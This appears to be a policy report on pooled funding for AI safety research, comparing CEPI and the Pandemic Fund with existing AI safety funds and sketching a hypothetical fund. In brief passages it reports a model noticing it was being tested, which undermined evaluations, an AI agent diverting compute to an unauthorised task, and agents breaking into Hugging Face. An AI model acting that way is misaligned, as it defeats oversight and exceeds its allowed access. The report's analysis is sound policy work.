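The foundations may matter more for the kind of money they give than for the money they attract. The evidence is strongest that their money is flexible. Over CEPI's two funding periods, private donors gave 87% of their money as core funding, compared with 55% for governments. The foundations therefore kept paying for work on neglected diseases while most new government money was going to COVID-19. They also signed agreements for their 2022–26 pledges sooner than governments as a group did.

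There is moderate evidence that the foundations' design work made a difference. Both foundations helped shape CEPI, but so did governments and outside scientists, and nothing shows that the plan would have failed without the foundations.

The evidence that foundations took the early risk is weak, since three governments shared that risk in 2017. The foundations pledged before governments did in 2022, but by then CEPI was five years old and had helped fund one of the world's most widely used vaccines, so they risked little.

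### What data would settle the question

For the Pandemic Fund, an evaluator could start by comparing what partners promised with what they spent, as other funds have done. The Global Environment Facility's evaluation office (GEF IEO) notes that projects that received less than half of their promised co-financing were less likely to be rated satisfactory. According to KFF's *Appendix Table*, the facility also excludes recurrent expenditures from co-financing, which removes one easy way to inflate the total.

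Partners might have provided some of the money anyway, so the evaluator would also need to know when each partner approved it. A loan that a bank approved before the country applied to the fund should not count as extra.

The unsuccessful applicants would provide the best comparison. In the first round, the board turned down 30 proposals that its expert panel had endorsed. An evaluator could compare how much development banks and governments later spent on preparedness in the places that won grants and in those that narrowly missed out. The difference would be a fair estimate of how much extra money the grants brought in. Because the board did not choose at random, the evaluator would have to compare proposals with similar scores. Some rejected applicants won a grant later, and the comparison would have to end when they did.

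CEPI has too few donors for a comparison of that kind, but its fundraising for 2027–31 could help show whether foundations' pledges lead governments to give more, because the foundations don't seem to have made their new pledges yet. Governments' draft budgets from before the foundations' announcement would show how much each planned to give. If Japan and other governments raised their amounts soon after the announcement, and their officials cited the foundations' pledge as a reason in official papers, that would be better evidence of influence than any ratio in CEPI's accounts.

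## Which AI safety work resembles what these funds pay for?

AI safety covers research and institutions meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Two kinds of this work come closest to what the funds pay for. Methods for checking that countries keep international agreements on AI resemble CEPI's vaccines, because these methods have no market and one good design could serve everyone. Training and equipping experts in countries that have few of them resembles the Pandemic Fund's grants. Independent tests of dangerous capabilities also need outside money, but money alone will not give testers access to the models. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is harder to finance in CEPI's way because nobody agrees on what would count as success. Incident reporting depends more on legal duties to report than on grants.

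### The case for calling AI safety a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford-led paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sets out the argument that AI safety knowledge is a global public good. Any number of developers can use the same safety method without using it up. The benefits are also hard to confine to one country, because a safer system protects everyone it might have harmed, wherever they live. The firm that pays for the research therefore gets only part of the benefit, and every other firm and government has a reason to let it pay. The argument applies to the knowledge but not to researchers' time or compute (the specialised chips that AI runs on), which are private goods.

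Rich countries have more reason to pay for AI safety than for a Lassa vaccine, because a serious AI accident could hurt the United States or China as badly as anyone. Blomquist and colleagues accept that leading states may fund it out of self-interest. But they describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state holds back because it fears that its rival will put its own money into more powerful AI instead. If AI safety is underfunded, the cause is more likely to be rivalry between rich countries than poverty.

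Blomquist and colleagues have several reservations about their own framework. One is dual use, since research that makes a system safer can also make it more capable. For example, tools for seeing how a model reaches its answers help people supervise it, but may also help them build a stronger one. Developers can exploit this overlap by describing ordinary product improvements as safety work. Another reservation is fairness, since poorer countries might have to follow rules that slow their development and that they had little part in writing, a fear they also had in climate negotiations.

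For a pooled fund, the most important reservation is that treating safety as everybody's job makes it easier for the few firms and states that build the most powerful systems to shirk it. Taxpayers may then pay for precautions that some of the world's richest companies should pay for themselves. A fund would therefore have to look for work that protects people well beyond any one firm's customers.

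### Five kinds of safety work

A published **alignment method** is close to a best-shot good, since one group's discovery can serve every developer. But it protects nobody from a developer who ignores it. If a single badly built system could do harm around the world, the protection that everyone gets is roughly

X = max(m₁, …, mₖ) × min(a₁, …, aₙ)

where each m is the share of the risk that one of the k known methods could remove, and each a is how fully one of the n developers applies the best of them. Suppose the best method could remove 90% of the risk, but the most careless developer gets only a fifth of the possible benefit from it. X is then 18%. A new method that could remove 95% would raise X to 19%, while getting the careless developer to apply half of the old one would raise it to 45%.

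Careless developers seem to be part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Alignment research is also hard to share without side effects. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improves its performance as well as its safety, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

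**Tests of dangerous capabilities** measure, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. One good test can serve every developer, so designing it is best-shot work. Running it is weakest-link work, because an untested model may be the dangerous one. Somebody also has to pay for new tests when models reach the top score or developers train towards the existing ones. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests riskier to share than some other safety work, because techniques that bring out a model's full abilities can also help a rival improve its own models. A test of cyberattack skills may also reveal weaknesses in a country's infrastructure. A test succeeds if it finds dangers that would otherwise appear only after release, but so far tests often fail to predict how models behave in use.

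**Incident reporting** tells others that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. It resembles outbreak detection, but its weakest link is the least candid developer rather than the least equipped country. A new virus can appear in almost any country, whereas the United States and China produced 89% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review backed by 29 governments. A fault in a widely used model will show up in many places, and a report from any of them may be enough. But if something goes wrong inside a developer's own offices, only that developer can report it.

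Developers have little reason to volunteer incident reports. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents the press doesn't hear about. Sharing reports is fairly safe, though governments first have to agree on what an incident is. A fund could pay for a database and analysts, but it could not force firms to report. Several governments have begun to introduce reporting rules, which would do more to get firms to disclose incidents. The time from an incident to its report would be a natural measure of success, much like the Pandemic Fund's 7-1-7 standard. The number of reports would be a poor measure because it rises both when reporting improves and when AI gets more dangerous.

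A **verification method** lets one country check another's claims about its AI, such as how much compute it used to train a model. Inventing one is best-shot work, but every party to an agreement has to apply it. Firms have almost no reason to develop one before an agreement exists, because nobody would buy it. Bucknall and colleagues rate research on verification among the safest for rivals to share. The methods can mostly confirm facts that the parties have already disclosed to each other, so they need not make anyone's AI more capable. The main danger is that one side secretly builds in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying people to find flaws. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent by working together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

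Success is also easier to define here. If testers secretly break the rules 100 times and the method catches them 95 times, everyone can interpret the result the same way. But a government might still cheat more cleverly than the testers. Methods for checking the use of AI chips are also at an early stage.

**Safety capacity** means people and institutions that can recognise and respond to harm from AI. Blomquist and colleagues class it as a weakest-link good wherever people develop or use AI. That classification seems right for misuse, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. The Singapore contributors estimate that the best of these are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading models, so an attack using AI could start in almost any country. The classification is less convincing for the design of the most powerful systems, which happens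 in a few places that already have experts.

AI firms have little reason to train officials in countries where they sell little. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues for AI development funds run through the UN and the development banks, because public money in these countries is short. Basic training is safe to share, but its success is as hard to measure as that of the Pandemic Fund, which can count the epidemiologists its projects have trained but not the outbreaks those projects have stopped.

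| Kind of work | Best-shot or weakest-link | Do firms already supply it? | Can countries share it safely? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Best-shot to discover, weakest-link to apply | Yes, where it improves their products | Partly, since some of it raises capabilities | None that people agree on |
| Shared tests of dangerous capabilities | Best-shot to design, weakest-link to run | Yes, for their own models | Not for the most sensitive subjects | Dangers found before release |
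| Incident reporting | Weakest-link, mainly among developers | Little, unless the law requires it | Mostly | Time from incident to report |
| Verification methods | Best-shot to invent, weakest-link to apply | Hardly at all before an agreement | Mostly, if they develop it in the open | Share of cheating caught |
| Safety capacity | Weakest-link for misuse | Hardly at all | Mostly | Response to real incidents |

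### Alignment research has no licensing decision

CEPI can tie its payments to a vaccine's progress through trials, after which a regulator decides whether to approve it. Alignment research has no similar series of tests or final approval. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that people do not agree on what "value alignment" means. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

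Running more tests gives only limited assurance. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 3,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. According to the Singapore Consensus, Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

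This contrast is not absolute, since a vaccine's licence can be suspended, as Ixchiq's was. A funder could also set narrow targets for alignment research, such as requiring a monitoring tool to catch 95% of the faults that another team has hidden in a model. But a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, so meeting such a target is more like getting good results in animals than winning a licence. A fund could use the result to decide on the next grant, but could not tell donors that the problem was solved.

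### AI developers have plenty of money

AI developers, unlike makers of epidemic vaccines, have a large and growing market. The Singapore contributors report that revenue from the leading models has grown by over 400% in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 will probably exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. The big developers have their own alignment teams, and in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research over four years.

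*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports that one leading developer spent at least 73% of its compute budget on purposes other than serving paying customers. Outsiders would struggle to tell how much of that went to safety research, because safety and capability research overlap. But the firm clearly had the resources to do more safety research if it wanted to.

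One reply is that firms spend on safety where it helps their products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Competition gives the agencies a strong reason to make the chatbot safer, but the developer may do too little because it recovers only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Suppose some safety work would cost the developer $6 million and save the agencies $10 million. If the developer can raise its fees by only half of that saving, it would lose $1 million by doing the work, so it won't do it.

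Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. The incentive to reduce those is probably even weaker, since most of the victims would be neither the developer nor its customers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a related problem, in which a firm's AI agent diverts computing capacity to an unauthorised task. When this harms other firms, the investors may not bear the full cost. Both models are theoretical, so they give reasons why firms might spend too little on safety but don't measure the shortfall. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that the race for market share can weaken the profit motive firms do have for safety.

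*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies a funding gap in exploratory research, which has high upfront costs and mostly benefits others, and treats public grants as essential for it. Firms do pay for some outside research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute are among the backers of a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. The fund is very small compared with what these companies spend on building models.

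Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimated that the world probably spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research, including spending by firms. This back-of-the-envelope estimate dates from March 2025 and may well be too low by now. CEPI alone raised about $420 million a year for 2022–26, so a fund of its size might have doubled that total.

The reply therefore holds best for verification methods and for capacity in poorer countries, which firms have hardly any commercial reason to pay for. It also holds for alignment research on dangers that AI products do not yet pose. It does not hold for work that makes a chatbot more polite or reliable, because a grant would mostly pay for what the firm would have done anyway.

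### Private firms control access to the models

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A fund with CEPI's income could perhaps train one such model now, but soon could not afford even one. Developers also have in-house models more capable than any they have released. Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that an international body studying the safety of these models would need privileged access to them and to their training data.

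This matters less for alignment research, since much of it can use open-weight models. It matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, which are most useful before a model's release. Developers run these tests themselves, with very uneven rigour. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep a firm from studying or publicising findings that would hurt its sales or invite regulation.

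A tester who depends on fees from the developer has a milder version of the same problem, as BCG did when it reviewed the Pandemic Fund. Independent testers therefore need money from elsewhere. A pool of government and foundation money would be a good source because no single donor could threaten to stop the work. The same argument applies to people who investigate incidents or check a developer's claims about its alignment methods. But even well-paid testers tend to miss flaws when they have too little access to the system they are testing.

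A fund can work with firms that own the key technology, as CEPI did with Moderna and CureVac by getting its rights through contracts. But large firms gave CEPI weaker terms than small ones did, and the leading AI developers are more like the large firms. CEPI's largest early commitment to a Bundibugyo vaccine was $50 million, which would cover only a fraction of one training run.

Besides money, a fund could offer developers independent testing. The Singapore Consensus reports that doubts about reliability and security are holding back customers, so a developer would benefit from a good result from a tester it did not choose. A developer that expects a bad result would still have good reason to refuse. CEPI's example is therefore useful for smaller developers and for alignment research that a firm is happy to share. Governments will probably have to require developers to allow tests of unreleased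 models and to report incidents.

### Rival states and short deadlines

During the pandemic, governments competed for vaccine doses, but few would have objected to a foreign laboratory finding a vaccine they could use. Many governments see AI as a strategic asset and may neglect safety if they think their rivals are neglecting it. A fund that shared its results with all its members might help one of them against another.

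Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate on verification methods and common protocols, such as standards for incident reports, with less risk than on tests or shared computing facilities. Chips that a fund buys for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. The list of Singapore contributors is mildly encouraging because it includes people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The contributors compare some safety research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share even though they compete. But agreeing on research priorities doesn't commit any of these firms to pay for anything.

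AI also changes too fast for a five-year plan, since the best systems improve markedly from month to month. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that international climate reports appear every five to seven years and that reports on AI would have to come out more often. In a scenario that Gan uses, AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. That figure is an assumption and could easily be wrong, but if it were right, a grant that took seven months to a year to start, as a typical Pandemic Fund project did, would begin only after two-fifths to two-thirds of that time had passed. In Gan's model, spending early is also better, because what researchers learn early reduces the danger at every later stage.

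A fund can raise money every five years and still spend it quickly, as CEPI did when Ebola broke out in 2026. Short grants from a common pool would suit alignment research and capability tests, which have to keep up with each new generation of models. Verification hardware and a staff of trained experts take years to build, so a five-year plan suits them better than a government's annual budget.

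## What joint funds for AI safety exist, and what would one modelled on CEPI need?

At least three funds pool money from several kinds of donor for AI safety or related work. The Alignment Project has awarded about $36 million, the AI Safety Fund has a little over $10 million, and Current AI has commitments of more than $400 million but spends mostly on other things. AI developers help fund all three. A fund modelled on CEPI would need to get most of its money from governments, have rules that keep developers from judging work on their own models, and plan for the possibility of raising much less than it asks for.

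### Three existing funds

The Alignment Project is the closest of the three to a small CEPI. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, launched it in 2025. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The backers include agencies of the British, Canadian and Australian governments, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, venture investors, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

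The list of backers gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out the governments' exact share. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), a British government press release, puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Governments therefore supplied less than four-fifths, and probably much less.

OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects the fund selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This is believable because the institute uses its own selection process. But a fund that gets a fifth of its money from one developer may still hesitate to support work that would embarrass that developer.

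The British government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August the institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely that year, though it still expected to run other academic grants. Alignment researchers lack the assurance that CEPI gives vaccine developers, who can expect the next payment when they pass a stage gate.

The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, started it in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners. The donors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* include no government. In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

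The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally ran the fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the forum took over, so the developers' own association now manages a fund that pays for independent tests of their models. Nobody seems to have planned this, and nothing suggests that the forum has misused its position. But a new fund should decide in advance who would take over if its administrator closed.

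Current AI launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. France provided €100 million, about a quarter of the commitments, and other backers include Google, Salesforce and the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists its aims as better access to data, open tools, and accountability. Only accountability, which includes auditing AI systems, comes close to safety.

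According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. In June 2026, 16 months after its launch, it made its first grants, which gave $3.2 million, less than 1% of its commitments, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon (The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*). The chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, replies that scale is not always the right measure. That is fair for a dataset in a little-used language, and the grants understate Current AI's activity because it also builds its own tools, but they are still small relative to its commitments.

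| | CEPI, 2022–26 | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | $2.11 billion raised | over £27 million awarded | over $10 million | over $400 million committed |
| **State share** | 81% of core funding, 83% of all money | under 80%, exact share unpublished | no government listed | about 25% from France, others unpublished |
| **Who decides** | Board of 12, eight of them independent | UK AI Security Institute, with expert advisers | Frontier Model Forum | A separate non-profit |
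| **Do developers pay?** | Not in any significant amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### New money in 2026

Donors announced several larger or newer efforts in 2026, but these differ from CEPI in purpose or in who pays. In May, Humanity AI, which pools money from foundations, announced over $18 million in grants for work on AI's effects on society (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). Two private funders offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, according to the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

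Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, pledged $250 million over five years to British safety research (The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*). That is about seven times what the Alignment Project awarded. But the pledge is for computing time, which cannot pay researchers' salaries, and its dollar value depends on what that time would otherwise cost.

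The nearest match to CEPI in size is a biology project by Biohub, a charity founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, which is building open datasets for AI with US government agencies, Meta and Google DeepMind. CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push* gives the total as $1.8 billion, but over $500 million of this is earlier federal spending on existing datasets. The project shows that foundations, governments and AI developers can jointly fund work on this scale. It helps that the companies want the data and can use some of it before the public does, which is harder to arrange for safety research.

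### Proposals for international institutions

In 2023, before any of these funds had made a grant, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out four possible institutions. One would build scientific consensus and another would set standards. The other two bear more directly on joint financing:

- A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. Its precedents include Gavi and the Global Fund.
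- An "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Its precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both proposals. The Collaborative might spread technology that people can misuse, and poorer countries might lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from it. The Safety Project might not get adequate access to models, and it might not be worth taking safety researchers away from the leading developers. Five of the 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, so they were well placed to judge the problem of access.

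The Safety Project is a version of what people often call a "CERN for AI". CERN lets governments share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and some safety research also needs more computing power than a university can afford. But a particle collider stays useful for decades, while the cost of training a leading AI model has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, a laboratory would need about 150 times as much money to train such a model in its fifth year as in its first (3.5⁴ ≈ 150). The laboratory would also become another competitor in the race to build powerful AI unless it only studied other developers' models, which would require their permission.

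Paying scientists where they already work, as CEPI does, avoids part of this problem. A similar AI fund would not have to move researchers into a new laboratory or keep buying the latest chips, but it would have the same trouble getting access to unreleased models.

Harris and Deb (2024) argue in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* that foundations should pay for a temporary international body now instead of waiting for governments. Their reasons are that AI develops faster than legislatures can act, that companies can move, or threaten to move, to places with weaker rules, and that foundations can spend quickly. The body would help governments coordinate their rules, bring experts together and publish what it learned. Harris and Deb estimate that American foundations gave over $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a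 third of it for governance and policy.

Like the proposed body, CEPI formed before it had serious funding, but the governments of Norway and India were among its founders. A body set up by foundations alone would have a weaker claim to coordinate public policy, and governments could ignore it. Deb worked for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he had some stake in a large role for philanthropy. The plan is more convincing for research and technical standards, which others can adopt because they are useful.

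### What to fund and who should pay

CEPI did better by choosing a short list of diseases than it would have by funding vaccine research in general. An AI fund should be equally selective. Verification methods are the best candidates for CEPI's kind of contract, because the fund can set targets in advance. It might support six designs for checking how a data centre uses its chips, and require each to catch 80% of planted violations in a laboratory. Designs that passed would then have to catch 95% in a working data centre, with another team planting the violations. The Alignment Project has a much wider remit, covering fields from economics to cryptography. That suits a science in which nobody knows where the next good idea will come from, but it gives a funder few grounds for stopping a project.

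Governments should provide most of the money, as they do at CEPI. Foundations could pay first and cover the set-up costs, but much private money for AI safety is not independent of the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity with $130 billion, controls OpenAI, and all but one of its directors also vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy, a news site about charitable giving. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund inside the company, if stockholders approve (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Investors have valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, so the stake could be worth almost $50 billion, over 20 times what CEPI raised for 2022–26.

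A new fund could therefore raise private money more easily than CEPI did, but would struggle to raise it from donors with no stake in the results. A sensible rule would treat a foundation as a developer if it holds a large part of its wealth in one developer's shares or if the two have directors in common.

Private giving would also rise and fall with the AI industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. If share prices fell sharply, many private donors would lose wealth at the same time, and developers might also be cutting their safety teams.

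### Whether developers should have seats

The best reason to give developers a seat on the board is that they know the technology and control access to it. A board without that knowledge could pay for tests that are out of date before anyone runs them. Developers might also give more money if they had a say.

Even a board with several AI developers on it would not be neutral, because they would be judging studies that could drive away one company's customers and help its competitors.

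Copying CEPI's rules would not solve this, because they let paying donors join the Investors Council. If four of a new AI fund's 12 donors were developers, they would have a third of the council's votes. They could also provide a large share of the money, and contributions count too when the council votes on the largest awards. An AI fund would need to bar developers from the council, or at least from votes on tests, incident investigations and anything else that concerns their own products.

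Developers could still advise the fund by sitting on a technical panel that comments on proposals in writing. The fund could publish the comments, except for confidential details. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project shows that a developer will give at least a modest sum without control over grants, but it is much less certain that one would give $50 million on those terms.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may prefer an institution of their own. They are planning a body to set safety standards without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If it succeeds, an independent fund will also need to check whether those standards are strict enough.

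### Publication, access and dangerous results

A safety method that stays secret helps only the people who have it, so the fund should normally require grantees to publish. Six governments and ten companies have already accepted this in principle. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), released by the Canadian prime minister's office among others, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and said they want a shared public repository. The signatories on 9 November included France, Canada, Norway, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China or Google. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

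Biohub gives its commercial funders early access to its data. An AI safety fund should not do the same for its donors, because other developers would be running systems without the safety improvements in the meantime. A short delay in publication makes sense when a tester finds a flaw that a developer has to fix. The contract should limit the delay, perhaps to 90 days, so that the developer cannot extend it indefinitely.

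Access to models is harder to secure by contract, because the largest AI developers do not need a grant of a few million dollars. A fund could appeal to the Paris declaration, whose signatories also promised "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". It could offer to pay for the evaluators and ask each company to sign an access agreement. The agreement would have to specify how long before release the evaluators get the model, whether they can switch off its safeguards, and what they may publish. Refusing to sign would be legal, but it would embarrass a company by breaking its public promise.

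Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. The AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*). If all the questions and answers in such a test were public, developers could train their models to pass it, and the answers might help someone do that dangerous work. The fund could publish the scores and describe the method, but show the questions only to vetted testers.

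Secrecy also protects incompetent or biased decisions. Critics cannot check whether CEPI's access terms are any good because its contracts are confidential. An AI fund could reduce this problem by publishing a list of everything it withholds, with a general reason for each decision and a date for reviewing it. The people who decide what to withhold should not work for a company that would benefit from the decision.

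### Rival states as members

Verification methods are most useful to countries that distrust each other, so a fund for developing these methods should ideally include both the United States and China. If only one side designs a method, the other will suspect a trick. A fund for tests of cyberattack skills should ideally not include both countries, because the results could show one where to attack the other.

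A fund could handle this by varying its membership by programme. Every member would work on verification and common formats for incident reports, while national institutes that already exchange secrets would keep sensitive tests. Britain and Canada, for example, plan to share sensitive AI reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the two governments' announcement, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*.

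The Pandemic Fund's voting rule could suit the verification programme, with rival groups of states taking the place of donors and recipients. Neither group could then impose a method on the other, but decisions would be slower and deadlock more common. If each group independently approved 70% of proposals, 49% would pass both.

Smaller countries might make this easier. The Astralis Foundation suggests they could act as neutral parties in verification. A fund with its headquarters and test site in such a country would have a better chance of attracting both rivals, though it would still depend on the rivals for chips and data centres to test.

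### When to close the fund

A fund's staff and grantees have good reasons to want it to continue, even when it has finished its work or failed. An AI fund should therefore close after a fixed period unless its members vote to renew it after seeing an outside evaluation. Five years would be long enough to develop verification hardware. The fund should also be evaluated after two or three years, so that it can stop programmes that new models have made pointless.

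The right time to close a programme would depend on its work. Verification work could move to a treaty organisation if governments signed an agreement. Capability tests could move to regulators once the law required developers to pay for them. If none of the verification designs worked, the fund should publish the failures and return or reallocate the remaining money.

Closing the fund carelessly would waste much of what it had built. Trained officials will still need salaries after the grant ends, and someone will have to keep dangerous test questions confidential. The founding agreement should set aside money for both and name the institution that will take over the questions.

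### A hypothetical $500 million fund

The sums in this example are invented, but the proportions come from CEPI. A new fund wants $500 million over five years and launches with pledges of $100 million, with $43 million (43%) from foundations and $57 million from governments.

By the end of the fifth year, the fund has received $300 million, or 60% of its target. Foundations have supplied $57 million (19%, the same as their share of CEPI's core funding) and governments $243 million (81%). Foundations have increased their commitment by a third, while governments have more than quadrupled theirs. If governments had only doubled their launch pledges, the fund would have received $171 million, about a third of its target.

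The money also arrives late. CEPI had pledges for only 44% of its original target after its 2022 replenishment and needed about four more years to reach 60%. At 44%, an AI safety fund with a $500 million target would have pledges of $220 million near the start. If it had already signed contracts for the full $500 million, it would have to break many of them, so it should sign contracts only for money that donors have promised in writing.

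The table shows the original budget and two ways of cutting it, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Original plan | Everything cut by 40% | Selective cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | 120 | 72 | 100 |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 120 | 72 | 90 |
| Safety capacity in ten countries | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Alignment research | 80 | 48 | 10 |
| Reserve for urgent work | 30 | 18 | 20 |
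| Running costs | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | **500** | **300** | **300** |

Cutting everything equally does the most damage to best-shot work. Suppose each verification design costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others. The original plan pays for six designs, which gives an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁶). The equal cut leaves enough money for three, which lowers the chance to 66%. The selective cut leaves enough for five, which gives 83%. If the designs shared a weakness, the chance would be lower in all three cases.

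If a thorough evaluation of a model costs $2 million, the selective cut reduces the number of evaluations the fund can afford from 12 a year to nine. The fund would have to leave out some new models, and should probably leave out those that resemble models it has already tested.

The budget for safety capacity falls from $10 million per country to $4 million. The fund could instead give four countries the full $10 million and the other six nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, giving all ten countries $4 million is better, as long as that is enough for a team that can deal with a real incident. If it is not, the fund should concentrate on fewer countries.

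Alignment research is cut the most because developers and other funders already pay for some of it. At the Alignment Project's average of about $600,000 per grant, the programme would shrink from about 130 grants to 17. This cut is the most disputable choice in the table. Someone who thinks the main danger is a powerful system pursuing its own goals, and that developers will not solve this in time, would cut capacity and testing first.

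Running costs would fall by only a fifth, because a smaller fund still needs lawyers, secure computers and people to review proposals. Those costs would take up 13% of the money instead of 10%.

### A levy, national institutes or separate grants

A levy on developers would solve the problem of unreliable donations. If the leading developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.06% would raise $60 million a year, as much as the hypothetical fund received. The companies that create the risk would pay, and no firm could rely on its competitors to pay for it.

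But a levy needs legislation, and the most important developers are in the United States and China. A levy in one small country might lead a company to do business elsewhere, the weakness Harris and Deb see in national regulation generally. A charge on revenue also costs a careful company as much as a careless one of the same size, so it raises money without encouraging companies to be more careful. Developers would probably demand a say in how the fund spent the money, so Parliament or a regulator would have to set the rate and choose the board.

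National institutes already exist and can handle secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to leading models. A new international fund would take years to match that. Britain and Canada are also considering staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. For urgent tests of unreleased models, giving such institutes more money seems better than funding a new organisation. But each institute answers to one government, which can change its priorities or withhold inconvenient findings. These institutes also do little for countries that don't have one.

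A joint fund can still start inside a national institute. Norway's public health institute hosted CEPI in its first years, and the British institute plays a similar role for the Alignment Project. If other governments gave enough to want a vote, the project could become a separate organisation without starting from nothing.

Grants from individual foundations are the quickest option. The Astralis Foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks of applying. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, supports Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. According to Stan, Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant, about as much as the whole first round of the Alignment Project. A committee of governments might have taken a long time to agree to give one small organisation that much.

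That freedom also means one foundation's mistake can affect much of a small field, because few other donors can fund an idea it has rejected. Several independent foundations reduce this danger better than one pool, provided they do not all follow the same advisers. But foundations cannot bring in as much government money as CEPI does or give rival states a place to work together, so they suit early and unconventional research better than verification.
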